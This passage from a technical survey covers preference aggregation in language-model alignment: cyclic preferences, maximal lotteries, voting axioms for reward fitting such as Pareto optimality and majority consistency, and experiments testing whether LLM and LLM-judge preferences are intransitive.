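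The team then used these models to train a Llama language model in three rounds of self-play, where the model's responses compete with one another. In their best method, round $t$ multiplied the reward term by $1 + 1/\sqrt t$ and the cyclic term by $1 - 1/\sqrt t$. With the larger preference model, this gave a length-corrected win rate of 41.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Fixed equal weights gave 40.6%, and the reverse schedule, which emphasised the cyclic term, gave 38.7%. The first round of the best schedule ignored the cyclic term, and even the third gave it only 42% of its fitted weight. Huang and colleagues see the schedule as a curriculum that teaches general quality before finer distinctions, but its advantage would also be expected if the cyclic term were mostly noise.

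### What to optimise when every response loses

A model that represents cycles correctly still leaves open what a language model should learn from it. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose an old voting rule whose result is a set of probabilities. Let $M_{ij}$ be the number of people who prefer response $i$ to response $j$, minus the number who prefer $j$ to $i$. A lottery $\pi$, which gives each response a probability, is maximal if

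$$\pi^\top M \pi' \geq 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } \pi'.$$

If one draws a response from $\pi$ and another from any rival lottery, people prefer the first at least as often as the second. The lottery $\pi$ is also the Nash equilibrium strategy of a game in which two players each submit a response and the one that people prefer wins. Linear programming can find $\pi$ in polynomial time.

Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 1. C wins 6 of its 10 comparisons, B wins 5 and A wins 4, so an idealised Bradley-Terry fit ranks C first. Training that only maximises this reward eventually always produces C, although three of the five annotators prefer B to C.

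In the maximal lottery, no response may beat the lottery on average. With three responses in a cycle, this means that the lottery has to break even against each:

$$\text{against A: } 3p_C = p_B, \qquad \text{against B: } p_A = p_C, \qquad \text{against C: } p_B = 3p_A.$$

The solution is 20% for A, 60% for B and 20% for C. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Condorcet's voters produce equal margins, so each response would get one-third. B gets the most here because C's large win over A makes C the strongest choice for an opponent, and B beats C.

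Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback has the same solution if people who are indifferent choose at random. This existing method trains a language model to do as well as possible against the rival that people would most often prefer to it. They tested a version of it on 2,048 synthetic comparisons of three colours that formed Condorcet's cycle. The language model learned to name each colour about a third of the time. A second copy, trained by RLHF, always named green, although green had no more support than red or blue.

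If one response beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), the lottery gives it a probability of 1, even if the rest form a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. They present the mixed equilibrium as a way to preserve minority preferences, since the language model keeps giving several answers. But that protection depends on a cycle with no overall winner. A response that beats every other by 51% to 49% gets all the probability, just as a unanimous winner would. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this collapse but prefer it to that of RLHF, which can collapse to a response that loses a majority vote.

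### Several criteria at once

The game above needs a single verdict for each pair of responses, but a judge may apply several criteria. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, note that combining criteria into one verdict is a common cause of cycles. They keep the criteria separate and look for a language model that does well on whichever criterion an opponent chooses. The Blackwell winner, an earlier idea named after the mathematician David Blackwell, is the model with the best worst-case result across all criteria and opponents.

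This goal can be too demanding. Suppose A always beats B on helpfulness, and B always beats A on harmlessness. A language model that chooses A half the time is guaranteed to win only 25% of comparisons, because an opponent can always play B and choose harmlessness as the criterion. No other mix guarantees more. If the opponent had to commit to its mix first, the language model could copy it and be sure of 50% on both criteria. Methods for solving the game by self-play rely on the order of moves making no difference to what each side can guarantee. They no longer work with several criteria because this is only true with one.

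Zhang and colleagues' solution is to restrict the opponent. Their Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner is the policy $\pi$ (a language model's distribution over responses) that maximises

$$\min_{k}\ \min_{\pi'} \Big[ P^k(\pi \succ \pi') + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big]$$

for each prompt, where $P^k(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance of winning on criterion $k$. The last term is a penalty that grows as the opponent $\pi'$ moves away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The goal is therefore to do well against opponents that resemble the reference model, on whichever criterion is hardest.

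The penalty also gives the best opponent a formula, so there is no need to train one. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response $y'$ by $\exp(-P^k(\pi \succ y')/\beta)$ and rescales the results, so responses that often beat the language model become more likely. For each prompt, the algorithm, PROSPER, samples responses from the language model and the reference model, finds the criterion on which the language model does worst, and trains it to do better on that criterion.

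In the experiments, each prompt had its own checklist, and each checklist item was treated as a criterion. On 100 held-out prompts, the preferences of the judge, a language model called Qwen3-14B, were often cyclic once it had enough responses to compare. Judging one item at a time reduced the number of cycles but didn't eliminate them. These results show that one model's judgments can be cyclic, but they don't show whether people's are. Noise would also produce more cycles as the number of responses increased.

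Zhang and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in four ways. RLCF, an existing method, scores each response on every item and combines the scores into one reward. The other three methods are PROSPER and two reduced versions of it. A different language model judged the benchmark responses.

| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
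|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, one overall verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, opponent fixed to the reference model | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

Keeping the criteria separate helped on Arena-Hard but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. Letting the opponent adapt helped on all four measures, by 0.6 to 4.2 points. Neither comparison isolates the effect of representing cycles, since a harder opponent or a focus on the weakest criterion could also improve training when preferences are transitive. The large gain over RLCF is even harder to interpret, because RLCF's judge scores responses one at a time while PROSPER's compares them in pairs. On five other benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, the PROSPER model averaged 71.7,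 slightly below the original model's 72.6.

### The costs in labels and in errors

The first objection is that a model that allows cycles should need more labels, because it no longer pools comparisons through a scalar reward. Huang and colleagues aim to reduce the computation needed for scoring, but their design also limits the need for labels. A table for 100 responses has 4,950 separate preferences, whereas the smaller hybrid describes all of them with 300 numbers. Trained on the same data, it also matched or beat the Bradley-Terry model's average, though this has not been tested with far fewer comparisons. Zhang and colleagues avoid paying for human labels by using a language model as the judge, and they averaged five queries per judgment to reduce noise. The cycles they handle therefore come from the judge, and a developer may have no reason to preserve them.

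A more serious objection is that training pushes a language model toward an evaluator's errors. In a pairwise model, one error can create a cycle that people's preferences don't contain. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C by 60% to 40%, and A to C by 55% to 45%. A beats both rivals, so the correct lottery always returns A. If the pairwise model underestimates A's share against C by 7 points, at 48%, its estimates form a cycle and the lottery becomes 45% A, 9% B and 45% C. Ranking by Borda score from the same estimates would still put A first. But people would prefer A to the mistaken lottery only 53% of the time, so the language model's behavior changes much more than its win rate.

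Formenti and colleagues propose a way to find such errors before they do harm. They train several preference models on the same data and treat high variance in their predictions as a sign of likely error. One language model, the leader, writes a response. Another, the follower, reads it and writes an alternative that makes the preference models disagree as much as possible about which is better. The leader learns to write responses that keep this disagreement small. People can then label the comparisons with the highest variance.

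In small experiments with a synthetic source of true preferences, this training increased the share of comparisons on which the models both disagreed strongly and got the true preference wrong on average. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses errors that all the models share. It also treats reversals of near ties as inconsequential. That is reasonable when the measure is win rate, but a near tie was enough to create the false cycle above, so a developer who plans to train toward a maximal lottery would need to set the threshold for a near tie very low.

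## The case for judging aggregation by voting axioms

Developers who fit one reward to many people's labels are using a voting rule, even if they don't intend to. An idealised Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score, and Nash learning from human feedback yields a maximal lottery. If annotators disagree because their values differ, neither method has a true ranking to recover, but each still determines whose preferences prevail. Halpern and colleagues argue that reward fitting is therefore a collective choice, and that the training objective alone can't show whether that choice is good.

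Voting theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties the result must have whatever the votes are. On this view, an aggregator is coherent if it has the properties its developer asked for. A close fit to the labels doesn't guarantee that, because a Bradley-Terry reward can have the lowest loss in its class and still reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

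The economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that take each voter's ranking of the same three or more alternatives and return one ranking of them all. He set four conditions:

- The rule accepts every combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
- If every voter ranks A above B, the result ranks A above B (the Pareto condition).
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how the voters order A and B (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
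- There is no voter whose preferences the result always follows (non-dictatorship).

Arrow proved that with finitely many voters, no rule meets all four.

A reward model's scores rank responses, so the theorem covers any method that fits scores to people's full rankings of three or more responses. An idealised Bradley-Terry fit violates independence, because adding C changed the order of A and B with the 81 voters.

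A rule breaks a condition if it fails for even one combination of votes, so the theorem doesn't show that a particular dataset will cause trouble, or that all rules are equally bad. It also doesn't cover pairwise preference models or maximal lotteries, which don't have to return a ranking, or rules that use ratings of how strongly people feel on a common scale.

The theorem also does not apply when few rankings are possible. Suppose one number describes each response, and each voter's reward is that number times a positive or negative weight. Voters can then hold only two rankings, one the reverse of the other. Choosing between these by majority vote meets the other three conditions if the number of voters is odd and at least three. With two numbers per response, three responses that don't lie on a line can appear in all six orders, and the theorem applies again.

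### Two requirements for a fitted reward

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) judge reward fitting by two axioms in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality, Arrow's second condition, requires that if every voter prefers one response to another, the fitted reward ranks it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a reward in the allowed class can produce it, the fitted reward produces that ranking. When the majorities form a cycle, no such ranking exists, so the axiom requires nothing.

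An idealised Bradley-Terry fit fails pairwise majority consistency. Majorities of the 81 voters rank the responses A, B, C, but the fit puts B first. The fit does satisfy Pareto optimality if each voter has a consistent ranking and the data cover every pair equally often. A response that everyone prefers to another then has the higher Borda score, as in the sure-thing test with voters in place of contexts.

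Every standard voting rule satisfies Pareto optimality, and Arrow's theorem gives no reason to abandon it. Ge and colleagues show, surprisingly, that ordinary reward fitting can violate it.

### How a linear fit reverses a unanimous preference

Their theorem concerns linear rewards. Each response has a fixed list of features $x$, and its reward is a weighted sum $r_\theta(x) = \langle \theta, x \rangle$ with learned weights $\theta$. A developer gets such a reward by freezing a language model and training only a final linear layer. The theorem also assumes that each voter's own ranking comes from a linear reward and that the data include every voter's verdict on every pair. Even under these favorable conditions, minimising any of a broad family of convex losses, including Bradley-Terry and the hinge loss, can break both axioms.

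The construction, with numbers filled in for a Bradley-Terry fit, goes as follows:

1. Start with three responses: A with features (2, 1), B with (1, 1) and C with (0, 0). Of the voters, 75% rank them A, B, C and 25% rank them C, B, A. The best fit scores A at 1.51, B at 0.76 and C at 0. The weights (0.76, 0) produce these scores, because B is halfway between A and C both in score and on the first feature. The second feature gets no weight.
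2. Add a near-copy of each response, A′, B′ and C′, with a first feature 0.1 lower. C′ also has a second feature 0.05 higher than C's.
3. Give the larger group of voters the weights (1, 4) and the smaller group (−1, 0). The larger group prefers C′ to C because it cares most about the second feature, and the smaller group prefers C′ because it dislikes the first. Everyone agrees on this pair.
4. Fit the reward to all 15 pairs. The copies nearly coincide with the originals, so the weights barely move, to about (0.71, 0.08). Relative to C, C′ loses 0.071 on the first feature and gains 0.004 on the second, so it ends up below C.

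| Response | Features | Larger group's reward | Smaller group's reward | Fitted linear reward | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 1.51 | 75% |
| A′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 1.44 | 65% |
| B | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.80 | 55% |
| B′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.72 | 45% |
| C′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.07 | 40% |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

The fitted model gives C′ a 48% chance of beating C, although C′ won every comparison between them. The fit also breaks pairwise majority consistency. Three-quarters of the voters hold the ranking A, A′, B, B′, C′, C, and the weights (1, 4) would produce it, but the fit produces a different ranking.

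The general proof shrinks the distance between copies and originals toward zero. In the limit, the loss is four times the loss for the three original responses plus a constant, so the best weights are the same as for those three alone. By continuity, the best weights stay close to these when the distance is small enough. The published proof gives the larger group the weights (1, 1), which would put C′ below C for that group. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that this slip can be corrected. A larger second weight, as in the numbers above, is enough.

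### Why an unrestricted reward would have kept it

If each response had its own free score, the fit would rank responses by the share of comparisons they won. The last column of the table shows that this ranking keeps C′ above C and matches the whole majority ranking. The linear reward has only two weights for six responses. It can express the right ranking, but the weights that produce it fit the disputed pairs worse, and those pairs dominate the loss.

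Halpern and colleagues explain that each comparison pushes the fitted scores toward the right order and also toward a wider gap. If each option's score can be set freely, the fit can widen one gap without affecting an unrelated pair. If all the gaps depend on the same few weights, fitting larger differences elsewhere can override a small difference that everyone agrees on.

The failure also depends on disagreement among voters. If all voters agreed on every pair, scaling up weights that order every pair correctly would keep lowering the loss toward its minimum, and weights that got any pair wrong could not reach a loss that low. When voters disagree, large score gaps raise the loss, because a large gap in either direction strongly contradicts some voter. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the effect to a finite budget for the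 size of the weights. Pairs whose options differ a lot, or differ in a direction common to many pairs, have the most influence over how the fit uses that budget.

They show that an explicit budget can reverse part of a ranking even with only one voter. Take a voter with weights (0.5, 1), who ranks a response at (1, 0) first, one at (−0.1, 0.1) second and one at (0, 0) third. If the budget requires the fitted weights to have length 1, the best Bradley-Terry fit is close to (1, 0.06), which ranks the response at (0, 0) above the one at (−0.1, 0.1).

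### Majority verdicts are not enough

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. Ge and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards and almost any nondecreasing loss, penalising only disagreements with the majority restores pairwise majority consistency. But they also prove that every linear rule using only the majority verdicts violates Pareto optimality for some votes.

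The proof uses nine responses with four features each. Eight of them have a single non-zero feature, equal to 1 or −1. The ninth, D, has 0.2 for all four. If $w$ is the size of the largest weight, D's reward is at most $0.8w$, while one of the other eight has a reward of $w$. No linear reward can therefore rank D first, although D beats all eight by majority. For each response that a rule might put above D, there is a group of five voters who produce these same majorities and all prefer D to that response. A rule that uses only the majorities must give every such group the same ranking, so for at least one group it puts a response above D that all five voters rank below D.

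### Repairing the rule

Ge and colleagues propose their own fix, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality* (LCPO). A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority. LCPO fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the remaining responses that some linear reward can put there without changing the earlier places or reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. In the six-response example, the scores run from 5 for A to 0 for C, and LCPO returns the majority ranking.

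LCPO satisfies both axioms. It also ranks a response first whenever most voters do, and a winner that moves up in someone's ranking remains the winner. For $m$ responses, it solves on the order of $m^2$ linear programs, each checking whether suitable weights exist. The data requirement is more demanding than the computation, because LCPO needs to know the majority verdict on every pair and which verdicts are unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these by sampling, or by first inferring each voter's full ranking from a few comparisons. The guarantee also requires that a linear reward can reproduce each voter's ranking. The work is theoretical, and Ge and colleagues say they did not aim to outperform existing methods.

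### Repairing the data

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the comparisons. They treat principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the voters. Three principles can often agree unanimously, which large groups of annotators seldom do. A reward model then violates Pareto optimality if it gives a higher reward to a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than its rival.

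A linear voter's choice between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between the responses' features. Suppose that the comparisons cover all directions uniformly, that every difference has the same length, and that at least two voters have different directions. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that minimising a loss such as Bradley-Terry then preserves every unanimous preference across the whole feature space. By symmetry, a voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of the fitted weights $\theta$ and the angle between $\theta$ and the voter's own weights. If $\theta$ reversed a direction that every voter favours, turning it toward that direction without changing its length would reduce its angle to every voter's weights. This would lower the loss, so the original $\theta$ was not optimal.

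Pairwise majority consistency can still fail in this setting, and Pareto optimality can fail again if the lengths depend on the direction. Lengths are easy to equalise by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the six-response example, this makes the difference between C′ and C about nine times longer and the difference between A and C less than half as long. Refitting gives weights of about (0.58, 1.51), which rank all six responses as the majority does. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, since the directions in the example are far from uniform. Balancing directions is harder and may require new comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many would be enough.

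### Repairing the reward

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as they are and let each response depart from the linear reward by its own correction, called slack:

$$r(c) = \langle \theta, x_c \rangle + \varepsilon_c.$$

Unlimited slack would allow any ranking, so a linear program minimises the total slack, $\sum_c |\varepsilon_c|$, while requiring every unanimous and majority preference to hold by at least a margin $\eta$, with each weight between −1 and 1. If the majorities form cycles, the method first drops enough non-unanimous preferences to break them. The resulting scores satisfy both axioms and rank any Condorcet winner first, with no assumption about the voters. Computing them takes one linear program, whereas LCPO may need many. The total slack is at most $\eta \lfloor m^2/4 \rfloor$ for $m$ responses.

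This guarantee covers only the responses in the data. A new response has no slack, so only the linear part can score it, and minimizing slack may produce a poor linear part. In one of their examples, a single voter ranks four responses that have one feature each. The solution with the least slack orders four of the six pairs wrongly, while a weight of the opposite sign gets only two wrong. A second program therefore penalizes each preference that the linear part misses, in proportion to the shortfall.

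They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions, used 768 features for each of the 2,000 statements, and counted the preferences that the linear part reversed.

| Method | All preferences reversed | Unanimous ones reversed | Other majorities reversed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
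| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% | 309 s |
| Least slack plus penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% | 722 s |
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | 2,979 s |

The Bradley-Terry fit reversed some unanimous preferences among real people, so the failure isn't confined to contrived examples. The size of the gap is less informative, because both programs fit the same preferences that the table counts, whereas Bradley-Terry fits the share of votes on each pair. The table therefore shows how well each method fits its training data, and a lower figure doesn't establish that a method ranks statements better on new questions. The difference between the two programs is also small compared with the variation between trials.

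### Large reward models aren't linear in fixed features

Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that developers often train the features together with the final layer. They regard the linear model as a convenient special case and say the cause is that responses share parameters, as they do in every practical reward model.

How much this sharing restricts a reward depends on the number of responses. With 768 features, a linear reward can produce any gaps between the scores of up to 769 responses, unless their feature vectors are affinely dependent. The scores of the few responses to one prompt would therefore be effectively free. The restriction comes from using the same weights for thousands of prompts.

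Hollender and Kraiczy show that both axioms also fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. They show that Pareto optimality also fails for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters stay within suitable bounds. They conjecture that it also fails for transformers of a fixed architecture.

Each proof fixes the class of rewards first and then builds a set of responses large enough to make that class fail. The polynomial construction needs 4 responses for degree one, 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. The construction for a network 100 units wide uses about 1.5 million. Smaller counterexamples may exist, but a larger model clearly has more capacity to satisfy everyone. The theorems show that no fixed size of these models rules out reversals of unanimous preferences. They don't show that a large reward model makes such reversals on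 the data developers actually use, and none of the three papers counts them in a reward model with trained features.

### Axioms that conflict

A developer who adopts Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency may want other properties too, but can't have them all. Ge and colleagues show that LCPO fails separability, which requires that if two groups each produce the same ranking, the merged group produces it too. A linear version of the Kemeny rule satisfies separability but fails Pareto optimality. Among the rankings a linear reward can produce, it picks the one with the fewest disagreements with individual voters. Restricting it to rankings that keep all unanimous preferences restores Pareto optimality but breaks separability.

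So someone has to decide which axioms matter most before using them to choose a rule. But the axioms make that decision explicit, whereas a developer who picks a loss function for convenience makes it without realizing it.

### Narrow majorities and strong minorities

Pareto optimality applies only when nobody disagrees, whereas pairwise majority consistency overrules minorities by design. In the six-response example, it requires the larger group's full ranking, and would do so even if that group had 51% of the voters instead of 75%. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is desirable. If two groups hold different weights and one grows from 49% to 51% of the voters, the required result jumps from the other group's weights to its own, though in many applications a blend of the two might be better.

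The axiom also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. In the earlier example of two contexts with probabilities of 60% and 40%, it would put A first, although B has the higher expected value. This objection applies to any rule that uses only comparisons, since comparisons don't record intensity. Even with a full record of intensity, we would still have to choose how to combine people's values. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that gives weight to equality would rank the first higher.

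Aggregation rules can also be judged by how much average value they lose in the worst case, instead of by axioms. Halpern and colleagues report bounds on this loss for annotators whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and who prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(k(r(y) - r(y')))$, where a larger $k$ means more consistent choices. For large $k$, always choosing the response with the highest Borda score can yield an average value lower than the best possible by a factor of about $k$ or more, though never by more than the order of $k^2$. If each annotator supplies one comparison, every rule can fall short of the best possible value by a factor of about $k/2$ in some case, and the maximal lottery never does much worse than that. By this measure the maximal lottery is the best available rule, even though it gives all the probability to a response that wins every contest by 51% to 49%.

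## Are observed cycles noise or structure?

When labels form a cycle, a developer can correct them, look for missing context or use a model that can represent the cycle. The right choice depends on what caused the cycle. The best evidence on causes comes from experiments in which a person or a language model repeats the same comparisons many times.

### Why counting cycles is not enough

Since random errors alone can produce cycles, finding some is no evidence that preferences are cyclic. The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far preferences are from a ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a person who prefers larger numbers to smaller ones, from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the person prefers 0 to 2, there is one cycle, but if they prefer 0 to 101, there are 100, because each number in between completes one.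 In both cases, reversing that one preference restores a ranking.

### What one noisy ranking allows

A better test uses the frequency of each choice. Let $p_{AB}$ be the share of repeated comparisons in which A beats B. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires that whenever $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least 1/2,

$$p_{AC} \geq \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}).$$

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 70% of the time. Each majority agrees with the order A, B, C, so there is no cycle. But SST requires A to beat C at least 80% of the time, so these rates fall short by 10 percentage points. (The Bradley-Terry model would predict 86%.)

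The requirement follows from a model in which a judge gives each response a fixed score, adds a random error to it and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and have the same distribution, the chance of picking one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores and never falls as that gap grows. When A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so A should beat C at least as reliably as A beats B or B beats C. Observed rates can fall slightly short of this because each comes from a finite sample, so the question is whether they fall short by more than sampling error would explain.

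### Seven language models and four lists of 50 items

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) examines whether cycles in the preferences of seven open-weight language models are noise or structure. Each model compared every pair of items within four lists of 50. For two lists, the comparison has a correct answer: which US city has more people, or which isotope has the longer half-life. For the other two, the models chose which joke is funnier or which person a self-driving car should sacrifice (from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on such dilemmas). The researchers presented each pair in both orders and under four versions of the prompt, labeled the options with random letters, and sampled each model's answers repeatedly.

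The test has four steps:

1. Rank the items by Borda score, and take every triple $i, j, k$ in that order.
2. Compute the average shortfall, $\max(\max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\, 0)$, over all triples.
3. Fit the win rates with one non-decreasing function of the gap in Borda score. This represents a judge with a single ranking, without assuming the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. Simulate 1,000 datasets of the same size from that fit, and see how often their shortfall is as large as the real one.

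In this test, a single ranking with random noise failed to explain the choices for nearly every combination of model and list. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Pooling answers from different prompts could create such patterns, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. The violations remained, and every result was significant at the 5% level, but the size of the violations varied greatly. The typical excess over the simulated shortfall was 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically detectable but too small to matter in practice.

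The control for labels is weaker. In the printed procedure, each pair of items gets its two letters once, and the letters stay the same for every prompt and order. If the code works the same way, a bias toward one letter would push all of a model's answers about that pair in the same direction. Fixing the prompt and order wouldn't remove this effect, and the test would count it as structure.

The third step also relies on an approximation, using Borda scores in place of the judge's unknown scores. Chawla and colleagues justify this for scores that lie close to their average. The approximation is less reliable for lists where some items win almost every comparison.

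### How many orderings the models needed

Chawla and colleagues suspect that each model contains several consistent orderings and draws on a different one from answer to answer. In their mixture model, ordering $k$ has weight $\pi_k$ and its own scores $\theta_{ik}$, so that

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_{k} \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\right].$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the probability that a choice is a coin flip, which covers cases where a model's output describes its choice as random. The fit allows up to five orderings. The table gives the effective number of orderings, which takes their weights into account. Two equally common orderings count as 2, and a 90/10 split counts as about 1.4.

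| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |

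The four entries marked † come from fits that converged poorly, so they deserve little weight. The entries near 5 are also uncertain, because the fit could not return a number above 5. On synthetic data, the fit recovered up to three orderings well in most conditions but did worse with five.

In eight of the 28 cases, the mixture model needs only one ordering, yet SST violations still exceed what noise would explain. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, for example, has an effective number of 1.00 but one of the largest excesses, 7.7 points. The mixture model therefore does not explain the violations in these eight cases.

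To check for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues predicted the win rates of pairs they had left out of the fit. The mixture did at least as well as single-ordering models in most cases. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, but small or absent for jokes and populations. They attribute the small gains to data that nearly fit one ordering, but their table shows more than one ordering for jokes in five of the seven models, so a higher estimated number of orderings doesn't reliably mean better predictions.

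### What the test rejects

**The SST test rejects one ordering with independent, identically distributed noise.** It leaves several other explanations open, some of which keep a single ordering.

The noise may be larger for some items than for others. The rates of 60%, 80% and 70% above fit a single ranking exactly if the errors are normally distributed and about 4.3 times as large for A as for B and C. Chawla and colleagues assume that SST must hold in the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices. But the model gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate SST, and their test doesn't refute it.

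The noise may also be correlated. Suppose B is a copy of A with a typo, and C is written in a different style. A judge whose preference between the two styles varies will rate A and B higher or lower together. A might then beat B 95% of the time but beat C only 55% of the time, while B beats C 52% of the time. This violates SST by 40 percentage points, although A has the highest average score and C the lowest. Preference datasets contain many near-duplicates, and so do the moral dilemmas, where two items can differ only in whether the pedestrian is crossing legally. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish correlated noise from several orderings.

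A third possibility is that the judge weights several criteria differently from pair to pair. This can produce a real cycle without any error or change of mind.

Even where a mixture predicts better, its orderings may not be separate value systems. Several orderings were needed to fit language models' answers about city populations, which have only one correct ordering. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two orderings with a combined weight of 41% put Denver third, and the most common ordering put it 41st, when it is actually 19th. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and say that the mixture's components have not yet been independently validated.

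Any fit uses only the number of wins for each pair, which also limits what it can identify. If half of the answers follow the order A, B, C and half follow C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. An equal mix of B, A, C and C, A, B gives the same result, and so does choosing at random. Distinguishing these cases requires assumptions about the form of the mixture.

For human answers to the moral dilemmas, the estimate was 2.57 orderings. The most common ordering (59% weight) protects children and pregnant women, and another (26%) protects doctors, executives and people who cross legally. These answers come from many people, so the finding is consistent with ordinary moral disagreement and doesn't show that any one person switches between orderings.

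### Judges that compare language models

Pairwise judges matter more directly to developers, who use them to label training data and rank models. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions. For each instruction, the judges compared three language models' responses in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, and the researchers averaged the probabilities from the two orders.

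GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate stayed between 21% and 23%.

Most of these cases are not cycles. The researchers treated any probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. If A beat B with a probability of 52%, B beat C with 52% and A beat C with 54%, they recorded two ties and a win, which counted as intransitive even though the Bradley-Terry model predicts these numbers. Without the tie category, the rates fall to 0.2–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.2–2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

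Much of the remainder is position bias. When the three models were close, 67 of GPT-4-Turbo's 68 intransitive cases came from instructions where at least one of its verdicts changed with the order of the responses. Xu, Ruis and colleagues argue that the judge's reasoning is also intransitive, like rock-paper-scissors, but with their standard prompt only one case supports this. Asking the judge to reason step by step made its verdicts less dependent on order but raised the number of intransitive cases from 68 to 153, so removing position bias is not enough to make a judge transitive.

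Small inconsistencies can still change a leaderboard. AlpacaEval ranks language models by how often they beat one fixed baseline. When researchers used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. The average win rates contained no cycle, but one appeared when the researchers used a single call for each comparison, with the two answers in random order.

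They recommend comparing every pair and fitting the Bradley-Terry model. With a correction for length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. *ELSPR* (2025) removes intransitive preferences from the data used to train judges. This is sensible when position bias causes the intransitivity, but like the filter in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, it may also remove valid judgments.

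### Do people have cyclic preferences?

Psychologists have argued over the same question since Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) reported "consistent and predictable intransitivities" in people's choices. Tversky used five gambles, ordered so that the chance of winning rose by 1/24 at each step and the prize fell slightly. A person who overlooks small differences in probability will take the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles. The difference in probability between the first and last gambles is easy to see, so the same person may prefer the last, safer gamble to the first, which completes a cycle.

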